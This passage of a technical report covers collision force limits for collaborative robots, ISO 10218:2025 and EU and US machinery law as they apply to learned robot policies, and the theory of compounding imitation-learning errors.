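| Techman TM5 | 11.4 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 427 | 292 |

The speeds are about 8% lower than the formula gives with these masses, so they are not exactly comparable with those for the housing robot, but the pattern is the same. Treating the pinned hand as free permits a speed three to four and a half times as high. Kirschner and colleagues did not run the robots that fast because they expected forces above the 500 N their device could withstand.

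Even at the lower speeds, all four robots exceeded 280 N at the contact point closer to the base, and the TM5 exceeded it at both contact points. The TM5 result is especially surprising because the researchers expected the formula to overestimate the force. They had no figure for the mass of the robot's moving parts, so they used its total mass.

Using a more accurate mass for the Franka arm did not help. The researchers calculated its effective mass from its pose and the direction of impact, and got 2.9 kg instead of 5.5 kg, which raised the permitted speed to 0.55 m/s. At that speed, the measured forces were 413 N and 347 N. A likely reason is that the formula treats the robot as a coasting mass, whereas a real arm's motors keep pushing until its controller detects the contact and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues argue that a usable model would need to include the robot's sensitivity to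 contact and its braking distance. They recommend measuring clamped collisions instead of calculating them.

They report the opposite problem for a person's back, where the formula mostly overestimated the force. That result is harder to interpret because the trapped-contact speeds they list for the back are identical to those for the hand, although the back is softer and has a higher limit.

Kirschner and colleagues favour applying the brief limit to a briefly pinned hand, since the sustained limit would slow the robot unnecessarily. The Fraunhofer experiments give this view some support. The volunteers' hands were strapped in place when the pendulum struck, so the impact thresholds describe brief blows to a body part that could hardly recoil. But this argument works only if the robot reliably lets go. If it keeps pressing, the contact becomes sustained and the limit falls to 140 N.

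### The model's assumptions

In their 2026 review, Zanella and colleagues defend one part of the model and criticise others. The original derivation assumes that the collision is completely inelastic, meaning that the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. The reviewers show that the force peaks before any bounce begins, so this assumption, which critics have called unrealistic, doesn't matter.

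The reviewers mainly criticize how the ISO method treats trapped body parts. It halves the permitted force for sustained contact but still uses the mass of a free hand, which gives a speed of 0.68 m/s for the housing robot. If the hand were trapped, the arm would hit it at that speed with about 640 N, more than four times the limit the calculation was meant to meet. The reviewers propose treating the hand's mass as infinite wherever clamping is possible, which lowers the speed to 0.15 m/s.

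The mass of the body part also depends on posture. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull it away. Estimating the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load can give a value that is too high or too low, depending on how the joints are bent and where the blow lands. The reviewers prefer a value specific to the robot's pose, though Kirschner's measurements show that using it can lead to excessive forces unless engineers also account for the robot's braking.

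The reviewers calculated how these choices affect the speed limit of a Franka arm without a gripper or load. Using the pose-specific mass and assuming the person's hand was free to move, the arm could move at 2.2 m/s on average. Allowing for clamping reduced the limit to 26% of that speed, and also using the simpler mass formula reduced it to 14%. The percentages are more useful than the 2.2 m/s figure, because that speed implies a force limit of about 400 N for the hand instead of 280 N. If the robot could not tell which body part it might hit, it would have to assume a trapped face and move at only 0.10 m/s. A system that reliably recognised the body part and ruled out clamping could let the robot move more than ten times as fast for most parts of the body. That would be difficult in the housing cell, where the workpiece may hide the hand.

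### Sharp tools and edges

All of these calculations assume a fairly blunt surface. The German Aerospace Center tested sharp ones, mainly using a KUKA lightweight arm. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments with tools such as a screwdriver, a knife and a needle on lamb tissue, artificial skin and, in some cases, a human arm under controlled conditions. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue and caused cuts and punctures. The researchers observed no injuries when force and speed limiting was switched on.

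The article gives no speeds, forces or depths for these tests, so readers cannot use them to work out how fast a robot may safely carry a knife. The Center concluded that robots are safe for collaboration only if they have force sensors, limited speed and energy, and tools without sharp edges. A robot detects a collision by the resistance it meets, and a needle can enter the skin with very little resistance. The same article describes a chess tournament in Moscow where a Universal Robots arm with power and force limiting broke a seven-year-old's finger. The causes it lists include a rigid gripper and the lack of sensors to detect people.

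For edges that are less sharp, the pressure limit can be stricter than the force limit. On the back of the weaker hand, the ISO limit is 190 N/cm² for sustained contact and twice that, 380 N/cm², for brief contact. Pressure is force divided by area, so the pressure limit is reached before the 280 N force limit when the contact area is below 280/380 = 0.74 cm². If the housing robot's part met the hand along an edge with a contact area of 0.6 cm², the permitted force would fall from 280 to 228 N and the permitted speed for a free hand from 1.35 to 1.10 m/s. These figures are optimistic because they assume evenly spread pressure, while the limits refer to peak pressure. Behrens and colleagues class contact areas of about 0.5 cm² as sharp, and the ISO specification does not allow sharp shapes on a cobot's surface.

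Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area allows twice the speed. For the hand, this holds only up to a contact area of 0.74 cm². Above that, the force limit determines the permitted speed, and extra padding no longer raises it, although padding may still soften the impact.

### Contacts that change from cycle to cycle

A programmed robot repeats the same path, so engineers can find the places where it might trap a hand and measure the force there. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and they estimate that three points and two body parts would take more than five hours. They consider such testing uneconomical for workcells that change often, since every change requires new measurements.

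With a learned policy, the conditions of contact can change without anyone altering the workcell. Suppose that in one cycle the housing robot approaches a free hand at 0.9 m/s. The formula gives a force of 186 N, well within the limit for brief contact. In the next cycle, the worker rests that hand on the product and the policy brings the housing down from above at the same speed. The predicted force is now 854 N, even though the two paths may differ by only a few centimetres.

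Speed also depends on how far away each predicted target is. With 100 milliseconds between decisions, a target 3 cm away corresponds to 0.3 m/s and one 10 cm away to 1 m/s. An error of a few centimetres in a single prediction can therefore raise the arm's speed from a permitted level to one three times too high for a trapped hand. The arm's pose affects the impact as well. The TM5 hit 46% harder when it made contact 20 cm closer to its base, and a policy that reaches around an obstacle may fold the arm in the same way. The policy also determines how the robot grips the housing, and so whether a flat face or an edge reaches the worker first.

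Engineers cannot measure every combination, so they would have to find the worst one the robot could produce and use a controller outside the policy to enforce a safe speed for it. For a hand that might stay trapped under a blunt surface, the formula gives about 0.15 m/s. Covering the last half metre at that speed would take 3.4 seconds instead of 0.5, which adds about a tenth to a 30-second cycle. The engineers would still need to measure the force. If the housing robot exceeded its limit by the same proportion as the TM5, it would press with about 210 N. That is acceptable for a brief contact but is one and a half times the limit for sustained contact.

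## What safety standards and machinery law require

The main rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in February 2025. ISO standards are voluntary, but they can have legal consequences. In the European Union, a machine built to an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In the United States, a standard can help show which hazards an employer should have recognised.

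### The robot and the application

Part 1 of the standard covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the application and is mainly for integrators, who combine the arm with a tool, a workpiece and a task. A factory that assembles its own workcell has to meet the same requirements. Nelson Shea (2025), who led the expert group behind the revision and works for Universal Robots, warns in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many such factories may not realise this. In the housing cell, the arm's manufacturer is responsible for its brakes and built-in speed monitoring, while whoever fitted the gripper and trained the policy is responsible for the complete application.

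The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the specification that contained the force limits. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts chapter by chapter. The rules for power and force limiting are now in the main text of Part 2, and the formula for speed and separation monitoring is in a binding annex. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions are in an annex that is formally only guidance, although the binding text refers to it. Nelson Shea expects ISO/TS 15066 to return eventually as a separate standard.

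The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be collaborative. The definition of an application now explicitly includes the workpiece and the task program (the instructions for a particular job). A learned policy takes the place of that program, so an integrator cannot leave the policy out of the assessment on the grounds that the arm was sold as a cobot.

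### Robot classes and performance levels

Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kg, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. All other robots are in Class II. The housing robot is in Class II because its moving parts weigh 20 kg, and limiting its speed to 0.15 m/s would not change its class.

The class affects how reliable the safety functions must be. Hartmann and colleagues list performance level (PL) d or safety integrity level (SIL) 2 for Class II, and PL b or SIL 1 for Class I. The two scales come from different standards, but both use the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave a safety function unable to act when needed. The table converts these rates into years for the housing cell, which runs 4,000 hours a year (16 hours a day for 250 days).

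| Performance level | Corresponding SIL | Dangerous failures an hour | Average years of operation per failure | Examples in ISO 10218:2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 to 25 | |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 25 to 83 | Class I robots |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 83 to 250 | Emergency stop |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 250 to 2,500 | Most functions of Class II robots |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,500 to 25,000 | |

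A dangerous failure causes an injury only if someone needs the safety function before a technician finds and repairs the fault. However, the failure rate applies to the whole chain of devices. If a scanner, a safety controller and the robot's stopping circuit each fail dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the total is 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is still PL d. At 5 × 10⁻⁷ each, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is only PL c.

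The 2011 edition generally required PL d for every safety function, along with an architecture in which a single fault cannot disable the function. The new edition sets a default level for each function, as Umbreit explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. An automatic protective stop needs PL d, while the emergency stop button needs only PL c, probably because it is a backup that depends on somebody pressing it. An integrator may deviate from a default level after a more comprehensive risk assessment. Sources disagree about whether the list of default levels, in an annex to Part 2, is binding. Umbreit, who sits on the ISO committee for robotics, calls the annex informative, whereas Hartmann and colleagues call it normative. An integrator who chooses a lower level should therefore check the wording of the standard.

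Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011, according to Nelson Shea. One of the new functions is a restart interlock, which keeps the robot stopped until somebody deliberately resets it. This could prevent the accident in which a worker frees a snagged housing and the arm suddenly moves. However, the interlock works only after a safety function has stopped the robot, not when the policy pauses. The integrator would therefore need a sensor that triggers a protective stop when the worker reaches in.

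### Risk assessment and contact tests

ISO 10218 leaves the method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. The integrator defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards in each task, and estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be. Measures to reduce the risk follow a fixed order. For a sharp edge on the housing, the first choice is to round it off, the next is to limit the arm's speed, and the last is to use warnings or training. Part 2 of ISO 10218 lists 22 tasks for the integrator to consider, up from 10 in the 2011 edition, including commissioning, software integration, changes to the application and disposal.

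ISO 13849-1, which defines performance levels, gives a general method for choosing one. The engineer decides whether the injury could be permanent, whether people are often exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. In the housing cell, a crushed finger could be permanent and the worker is beside the arm all day. The method therefore gives PL d if the worker could pull the hand away in time and PL e otherwise. A standard for a specific type of machine takes precedence over a general one, so the default of PL d in ISO 10218 applies. But the general method would give PL d here only if the worker could avoid the harm, which is a good reason to keep the arm slow near hands.

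For power and force limiting, Part 2 requires the integrator to measure the force and pressure of possible contacts. An annex describes the measuring device, including its springs and damping material, and how to choose the worst cases. The instruction handbook must state the effective masses, contact areas and limits the design relies on. Hartmann and colleagues expect these duties to lengthen commissioning, and suggest that simulation could identify the critical contact points and eventually replace many measurements. For now, using simulation to choose test points is safer than using it to replace measurements, because the simple collision formula underestimated the clamping force on all four cobots that Kirschner and colleagues tested.

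The standard also affects how engineers collect demonstrations and test policies. In manual reduced-speed mode, the robot may move no faster than 0.25 m/s. An engineer who stands within reach while a new policy first runs at 1 m/s would therefore need the optional high-speed manual mode. That mode is only for checking programs, not for production, and the engineer must hold a three-position switch that stops the robot when released or squeezed too hard. For remote control, the 2025 edition sets conditions for activation and rules on the priority of local control, which matter when one person steers the arm through a screen while another refills the parts bin.

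### The separation distance

With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. The minimum distance between them is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The terms have the following meanings:

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the system reacts and the robot brakes.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers during the reaction time, before braking begins.
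- S_s is the distance the robot covers while braking.
- C is the distance a body part can intrude into the monitored zone before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

If the person walks towards the robot at speed v_h and the robot moves towards the person at speed v_r, with reaction time T_r, braking time T_s and constant deceleration, the formula becomes

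S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The usual assumption for a person whose speed the system does not measure is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the housing robot moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in 0.3 seconds, and that C, Z_d and Z_r together come to 0.2 m. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

The person's movement accounts for almost 60% of the distance, so a faster reaction shortens that distance by more than the robot would travel in the time saved. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm.

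The braking time has to be reliable as well. Part 1 now includes safety functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. For robots without these functions, the manufacturer must supply measurements of both at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach. The housing robot carries a 2 kg part with its arm extended, so an integrator who uses the figure for an empty, folded arm could set the separation distance too short.

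Slowing the arm shortens the required separation distance. If braking time falls in proportion to speed, the requirement for this robot is S = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v², which gives 0.69 m at 0.5 m/s and 0.45 m at 0.15 m/s. Even a robot that is barely moving needs 0.36 m, because the person can approach while the system reacts and because the sensors are imprecise. The robot must come closer than that to hand someone a housing, so the handover needs another method. A practical design would use separation monitoring to allow 1 m/s while nobody is near, then power and force limiting at about 0.15 m/s for the final approach.

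The formula uses the reaction time of the safety system, which does not have to wait for the policy. If the stop depended on a policy that processed a new image only every 0.8 seconds, the reaction time could be 0.8 seconds or more, which would require a distance of at least 2.91 m.

### Two ways to classify a learned policy

Hartmann and colleagues report no requirement in ISO 10218:2025 specific to machine learning. An integrator can still use a learned policy by treating it as an untrusted task program. The policy may command any motion, but conventional safety functions keep the arm within fixed limits on speed, force and workspace, so the policy itself needs no performance level. This works only if the safety functions have their own sensors or trustworthy inputs and the policy cannot change their settings. The 2025 edition helps with the second condition by requiring checksums, short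 codes that reveal whether a safety setting has been altered.

The approach does not cover some hazards, such as a dropped housing or a sharp edge. The integrator has to remove them by design or add a safety function, such as a grip that stays closed until a sensor confirms that the worker is holding the part. Otherwise, the application's safety still depends on the policy.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) draw a similar distinction in ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Usage level A covers AI inside a safety function, level C covers AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI separated from the function well enough to have no effect on it. The housing policy would be at level C because it affects how often the protective stop has to act. If that stop fails dangerously once in 250 years,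 a policy that seldom drives the arm towards people is less likely to need it during the failure than one that does so every hour.

The other approach is to have the learned system perform a safety function. For instance, a neural network could recognise hands in the camera images and decide when the arm must stop. At ten decisions a second, it would make 36,000 an hour, so to stay below 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, it would have to average fewer than one dangerous error in 36 billion decisions.

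Certification is harder than that comparison suggests, because the failure rates behind performance levels mainly describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. Design and software errors recur whenever the same conditions do, and engineers control them through specifications, reviews and tests of each software module. Nobody can write a complete specification of what a hand looks like in a camera image, or review millions of network weights line by line. Using two identical networks wouldn't solve the problem either, because both would miss a hand in the same unusual glove, whereas two relays rarely stick at the same moment.

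Existing standards offer limited help with this. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the basic standard for functional safety, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is less restrictive and divides AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing functional-safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. A small network with a narrow task might reach Class II, but a large vision-language-action model would probably belong in Class III. TR 5469 contains only guidance, but in 2025 ISO and IEC were still drafting a three-part successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would include requirements.

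A learned hand detector can still be useful without certification. It could slow the arm earlier than the conventional stop would, as long as the safety case doesn't rely on it. The certified scanner would then have to provide enough protection by itself.

### When engineers retrain the policy

Retraining changes the task program, which is part of the application, so the integrator should reopen the risk assessment. The amount of work depends on what the original assessment relied on. For example, engineers might add 100 demonstrations so the robot can pick housings from a new type of bin. If the original contact tests covered the worst motions the safety functions allow, their results still apply, because the new policy has to stay within the same limits. The engineers would mainly need to check what those limits don't control, such as how the gripper holds the housing, when it lets go and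 how often the protective stop acts. They would also need to check the new bin, since its rim may create a place where a hand can be trapped.

If the original assessment instead assumed that the policy always approached from the left, where nothing could trap a hand, even a few new demonstrations could make that assumption false. The engineers would then have to repeat the contact tests or enforce the approach direction with a safety function. A policy that keeps learning during production is even harder to assess, because the application changes while people work beside it. Releasing fixed, numbered versions avoids this problem. A checksum on the policy file would show whether the robot was running the assessed version, although the standard requires one only for safety settings.

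### The EU Machinery Regulation

Machines sold or put into service in the European Union must comply with Directive 2006/42/EC until 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. A housing cell that starts work in February 2027 will therefore come under the Regulation, even if it is identical to one that started in December 2026 under the Directive.

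The Regulation introduces rules for machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If such a system performs a safety function, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by an EU country to check products, must assess it. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirmed that manufacturers cannot avoid this assessment by following a standard, and that this applies to the whole category of products that includes these systems. This rule does not cover a housing policy that performs no safety function, but it might cover a learned hand detector that stops the arm.

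Whether a frozen detector is covered depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". The term could exclude a network that engineers train and then freeze, because it does not evolve by itself, or it could include any function whose behaviour comes from training data. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but it would exempt many frozen detectors whose errors are just as hard to predict. A subgroup of the Commission's expert group is working on AI for the group's guide to the Regulation, though the guide will not be binding. Until courts or authorities settle this, a manufacturer of a frozen detector would be wise to ask a notified body early.

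Additional rules for control systems with self-evolving behaviour prohibit them from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and require that people be able to correct the machine at any time. For the housing arm, a certified workspace limit would enforce the spatial part of the first rule. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover hazards from changes in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale.

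A factory becomes legally responsible as a manufacturer if it later makes a "substantial modification" to a machine, which can be digital. The change must be one the original manufacturer did not plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or strength. Routine retraining within unchanged limits would rarely meet all these conditions, but retraining the robot to throw small parts into a bin and adding a light curtain to protect people from them probably would. The threshold is higher than the one for reopening a risk assessment, so a factory may have to reassess a policy without becoming a manufacturer.

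*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) listed both parts of ISO 10218:2025 as harmonised standards under the old Directive from 7 September 2026. The resulting presumption of conformity ends with the Directive on 20 January 2027, so the European Commission has to list the standard again under the Regulation. In April 2026, reviewers were checking around 670 standards for this purpose, and the Commission planned to restrict the listing of any standard that did not cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety. A restricted listing would still help the housing cell's integrator with ordinary robot hazards, but not with a learned safety function.

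The expert group also discussed physical guards. France pointed out that the Regulation appears to require physical barriers against moving parts, while a draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where guards are impractical. Some members objected that guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement. The outcome matters for collaborative applications because they often use safety functions instead of fences.

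### What the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed

The EU's AI Act sets requirements such as risk management and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system that served as a safety component of a machine could therefore have been subject to both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of this overlap. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. As a result, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

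The Commission must now transfer the relevant requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it adopts under powers given by the EU's legislators. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the deadline as 2 August 2028. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the Commission must adopt the rules in time for them to apply from that date. The additional AI requirements could therefore start to apply up to a year and a half after the Machinery Regulation does. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the corresponding requirements of the Machinery Regulation.

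Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, argue that this leaves workers' protection in limbo, because a standard cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. In their example, a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague, and no record exists that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements still apply, including a notified body's assessment of self-evolving safety systems, so the gap is narrower than "limbo" suggests. The Regulation also requires these systems to record data about their safety decisions, which manufacturers must keep for a year. But the records serve only to demonstrate compliance to authorities, so the driver might still have no right to see them.

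The Omnibus changes little for a housing policy outside the safety functions. It mainly affects AI that detects people, triggers a stop or otherwise protects workers. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the term "safety component" further could remove systems such as AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. How much outside scrutiny a learned feature receives would then depend on whether it counts as assisting or protecting.

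### Standards and law in the United States

In the United States, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), an industry group, published the national version of ISO 10218:2025, called ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in September 2025, according to The Robot Report's *Updated ANSI/A3 standards address industrial robot safety* (2025). It reproduces both parts of the ISO standard in full. A3 later added a third part for companies that use robot cells. Experts in the United States and Canada developed it because the ISO standards do not address users, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*. The third part is useful for learned control because the company that uses a robot may keep collecting demonstrations and retraining the policy long after the integrator has left.

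US federal law does not require a company to obtain an equivalent of the EU's notified-body assessment before selling a robot with a learned safety function. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no regulation specifically for industrial robots. It relies on general rules, including employers' duty to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The robot safety standard R15.06 is voluntary, but inspectors can use it as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

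Another federal rule requires employers to shut off and lock dangerous energy sources during servicing, including the maintenance work that accounted for most of the deaths in Layne's census. The rule applies however the robot learned its task, so a technician who has to reach into the gripper to free a jammed housing cannot rely on the policy having paused.

### Robots that must balance

These rules fit an arm bolted to the floor better than a humanoid robot. ISO's scope for Part 2 excludes mobility hazards when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. If a two-legged robot handed over the housings, ISO 10218 could help with hazards from its arms but not from its walking or falling. Cutting the power can safely stop a fixed arm, but it could make a two-legged robot fall onto the worker.

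ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they use legs or wheels. It was at the working-draft stage in 2025, and ISO normally allows up to three years to develop a new standard. Until it is published, the integrator of a balancing robot has to base much of the safety argument on ISO 12100 and other general standards, and there is no agreed test for a safe stop.

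## The theory of imitation errors and rare events

Performance levels depend on failure rates that engineers can estimate. For a learned policy, the obvious equivalent is the error rate on recorded demonstrations, which can be misleadingly low. Small errors can take the arm into situations that no demonstrator encountered, where the policy makes more errors. Other situations are so rare or so dangerous that the demonstrations don't include them, so even a policy that copies the demonstrator perfectly has no example of how to respond.

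### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how far errors can compound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Let ε be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action, averaged over the situations the demonstrators met, and let T be the number of decisions in a cycle. Each decision carries a penalty between 0 and 1, so the total penalty for a cycle is at most T. For the housing robot, T = 300. If ε = 0.001 and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a cycle is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

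Until its first mistake, the policy does what the demonstrator did, so the arm stays in familiar situations and ε applies. After a mistake, the arm may be somewhere no demonstrator took it, and the policy could get every later decision wrong. A mistake at decision t can therefore add a cost of up to T − t + 1, one for each decision left. If mistakes are equally likely throughout the cycle, the expected added cost is at most

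ε × (300 + 299 + … + 1) = 0.001 × 45,150 ≈ 45

Ross and Bagnell's bound is twice as high, εT² = 90 out of 300, because ε is an average and the mistakes may come early. A policy with a 30% chance of going wrong on its first decision, and no chance on the others, also has an average error rate of 0.001. If it never recovers from that first mistake, it gets all 300 decisions wrong in 30% of cycles, an average of 90 per cycle. Doubling the cycle to 600 decisions would quadruple the bound to 360.

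The bound is a worst case, but growth of this kind does occur in simple problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence and uses each answer as the input for the next. The expected number of wrong answers is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

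This happens when one mistake inverts every later answer until another mistake inverts them back. With the housing robot's figures, the formula gives about 37 wrong answers, compared with 0.3 for a program that always receives the correct previous answer. With a robot arm, a mistake often has less effect on later actions. If the arm drifts 1 cm to the left, the camera image hardly changes and the policy may steer it back.

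### Corrections on the robot's own states

The usual remedy is to collect training data in the situations that the policy reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell called their method for doing this DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, run it and record the situations it reaches. The demonstrator then labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The engineers add the labelled situations to the existing data, train a new policy on the combined set and repeat.

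One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the track floats in space and the kart can fall off at any point. A policy trained only on a person's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The policy trained on its play often got stuck right in front of obstacles, where the planner had never been.

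The guarantee for DAgger depends on how easily the demonstrator could repair a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately. The proof compares two runs that differ in a single decision. In the first, the policy controls the arm for t decisions and the demonstrator finishes the cycle. In the second, the policy makes one more decision before the demonstrator takes over. That decision raises the total cost only if it is wrong, and then by at most u. Adding up all T decisions gives an extra cost of at most uTε, plus a constant.

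If u = 1, the bound on the housing robot's extra cost is 0.3 plus the constant, instead of 90. If the demonstrator needs a second to correct a mistake, u is about 10 and the 0.3 becomes about 3. But if the damage lasts until the end of the cycle, u can reach 300 and the bound is back at 90. A demonstrator can correct an arm that has drifted, but can't undo the injury when a housing falls on somebody's foot. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the mistakes that injure people. The cost scale also understates these mistakes, since it counts a crushed finger as no worse than a cycle of clumsy movements.

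The other conditions are also demanding. Here ε is the error rate on the states the policy itself reaches, which may be higher than on the demonstrator's. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also requires the training loss to be strongly convex, or bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and a neural network's loss is not. For a diffusion policy, DAgger is therefore a sensible procedure without a strict guarantee. It is also hazardous, because it involves letting an imperfect policy reach situations it handles badly. In the housing cell, the early rounds should use a dummy hand.

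### When actions are continuous

The theorems above treat each action as right or wrong. That suits a game played with buttons, but the housing policy outputs positions, and a learned position almost never matches the demonstrated one exactly. If every mismatch counted as an error, ε would be 1 and the bound would be useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove this for a simple case. From n points on a curve of limited steepness, a program can learn the curve to within about 1/n, yet the expected share of points it gets exactly right is zero. An error rate of 0.001 for the housing robot only makes sense with a tolerance, such as 1 cm, and errors within the tolerance can still build up.

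How fast imitation errors build up depends on stability. In an exponentially stable system, the effect of a small push shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that imitation errors can still grow exponentially when the arm is stable both by itself and under the demonstrator's control. They constructed tasks in which the execution error grows at least in proportion to 1.05^H times the achievable training error, where H is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. The result holds for every policy that is smooth, has no memory and uses either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. If the system itself may be unstable, the factor can be 2^H, and no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid it.

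An error of 1 mm that grew by 5% with each decision would reach 10 cm after about 95 decisions, or 9.5 seconds. If it doubled with each decision, it would take seven decisions, or 0.7 seconds. These rates come from tasks designed to be difficult, not from measurements of a real arm.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations because the demonstrators never strayed in one particular direction. Close to the demonstrated path, a single number, a, describes how the policy reacts to a deviation in that direction. With one choice of parameters, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.4 + a in one system and by −0.9 + a in the other. A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so no value of a puts both inside it. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which gives multipliers of 1.15 and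 −1.15, so the deviation grows by 15% a step in either system. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not imitate the demonstrator.

When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on one of their constructed systems, the error on held-out demonstrations fell during training while the error in execution rose. Even random movements did better than the learned policies. Engineers often pick the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, which in a case like this would be a worse one.

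More varied demonstrations can prevent the error from growing exponentially. If the demonstrated states are spread widely enough around the path and the demonstrator reliably corrects deviations, the error of plain behaviour cloning grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Gao and colleagues advise engineers to check for causes such as poor data coverage before blaming imitation failures on supervised learning itself. For the housing robot, 500 nearly identical handovers may be less useful than 200 that begin from many different positions.

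### Action sequences and added noise

Chi's diffusion policy executes several actions before it takes a new observation, a practice called action chunking. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can limit imitation errors, although control engineers usually distrust movement without feedback. During a chunk, the policy cannot react to its own errors and amplify them. If the system is stable without feedback from the policy, a deviation shrinks before the next decision. The paper proves that the total error then stays within a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the cycle is. The chunks can be fairly short, but the robot has to execute them, because predicting a long sequence and using only its first action does not give the same protection.

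Many robot arms have the kind of stability the theorem needs, because the policy sends a target position and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards it. In the group's simulations, chunks helped an arm with such a controller hang up a tool, but were disastrous for a running robot without one. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyses how the controller's gain, or how strongly it corrects a position error, affects the growth of imitation errors. A technician who stiffens the arm's response by raising the gain may therefore change how a policy behaves without editing the policy.

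For unstable systems, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues recommend adding noise while the demonstrator works. The robot executes a slightly disturbed version of each action, and the computer records the action the demonstrator intended, so the data include small deviations and their corrections. In the version they analysed, half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, and the error grows at most in proportion to T. In simulated running tasks, this worked about as well as DAgger without running the learned policy to collect data, which is an advantage near people. However, the proof assumes smooth dynamics, and contact isn't smooth because a housing stops abruptly when it touches a hand. Adding noise to the last few centimetres of a handover would also shake a 2 kg part next to somebody's fingers.

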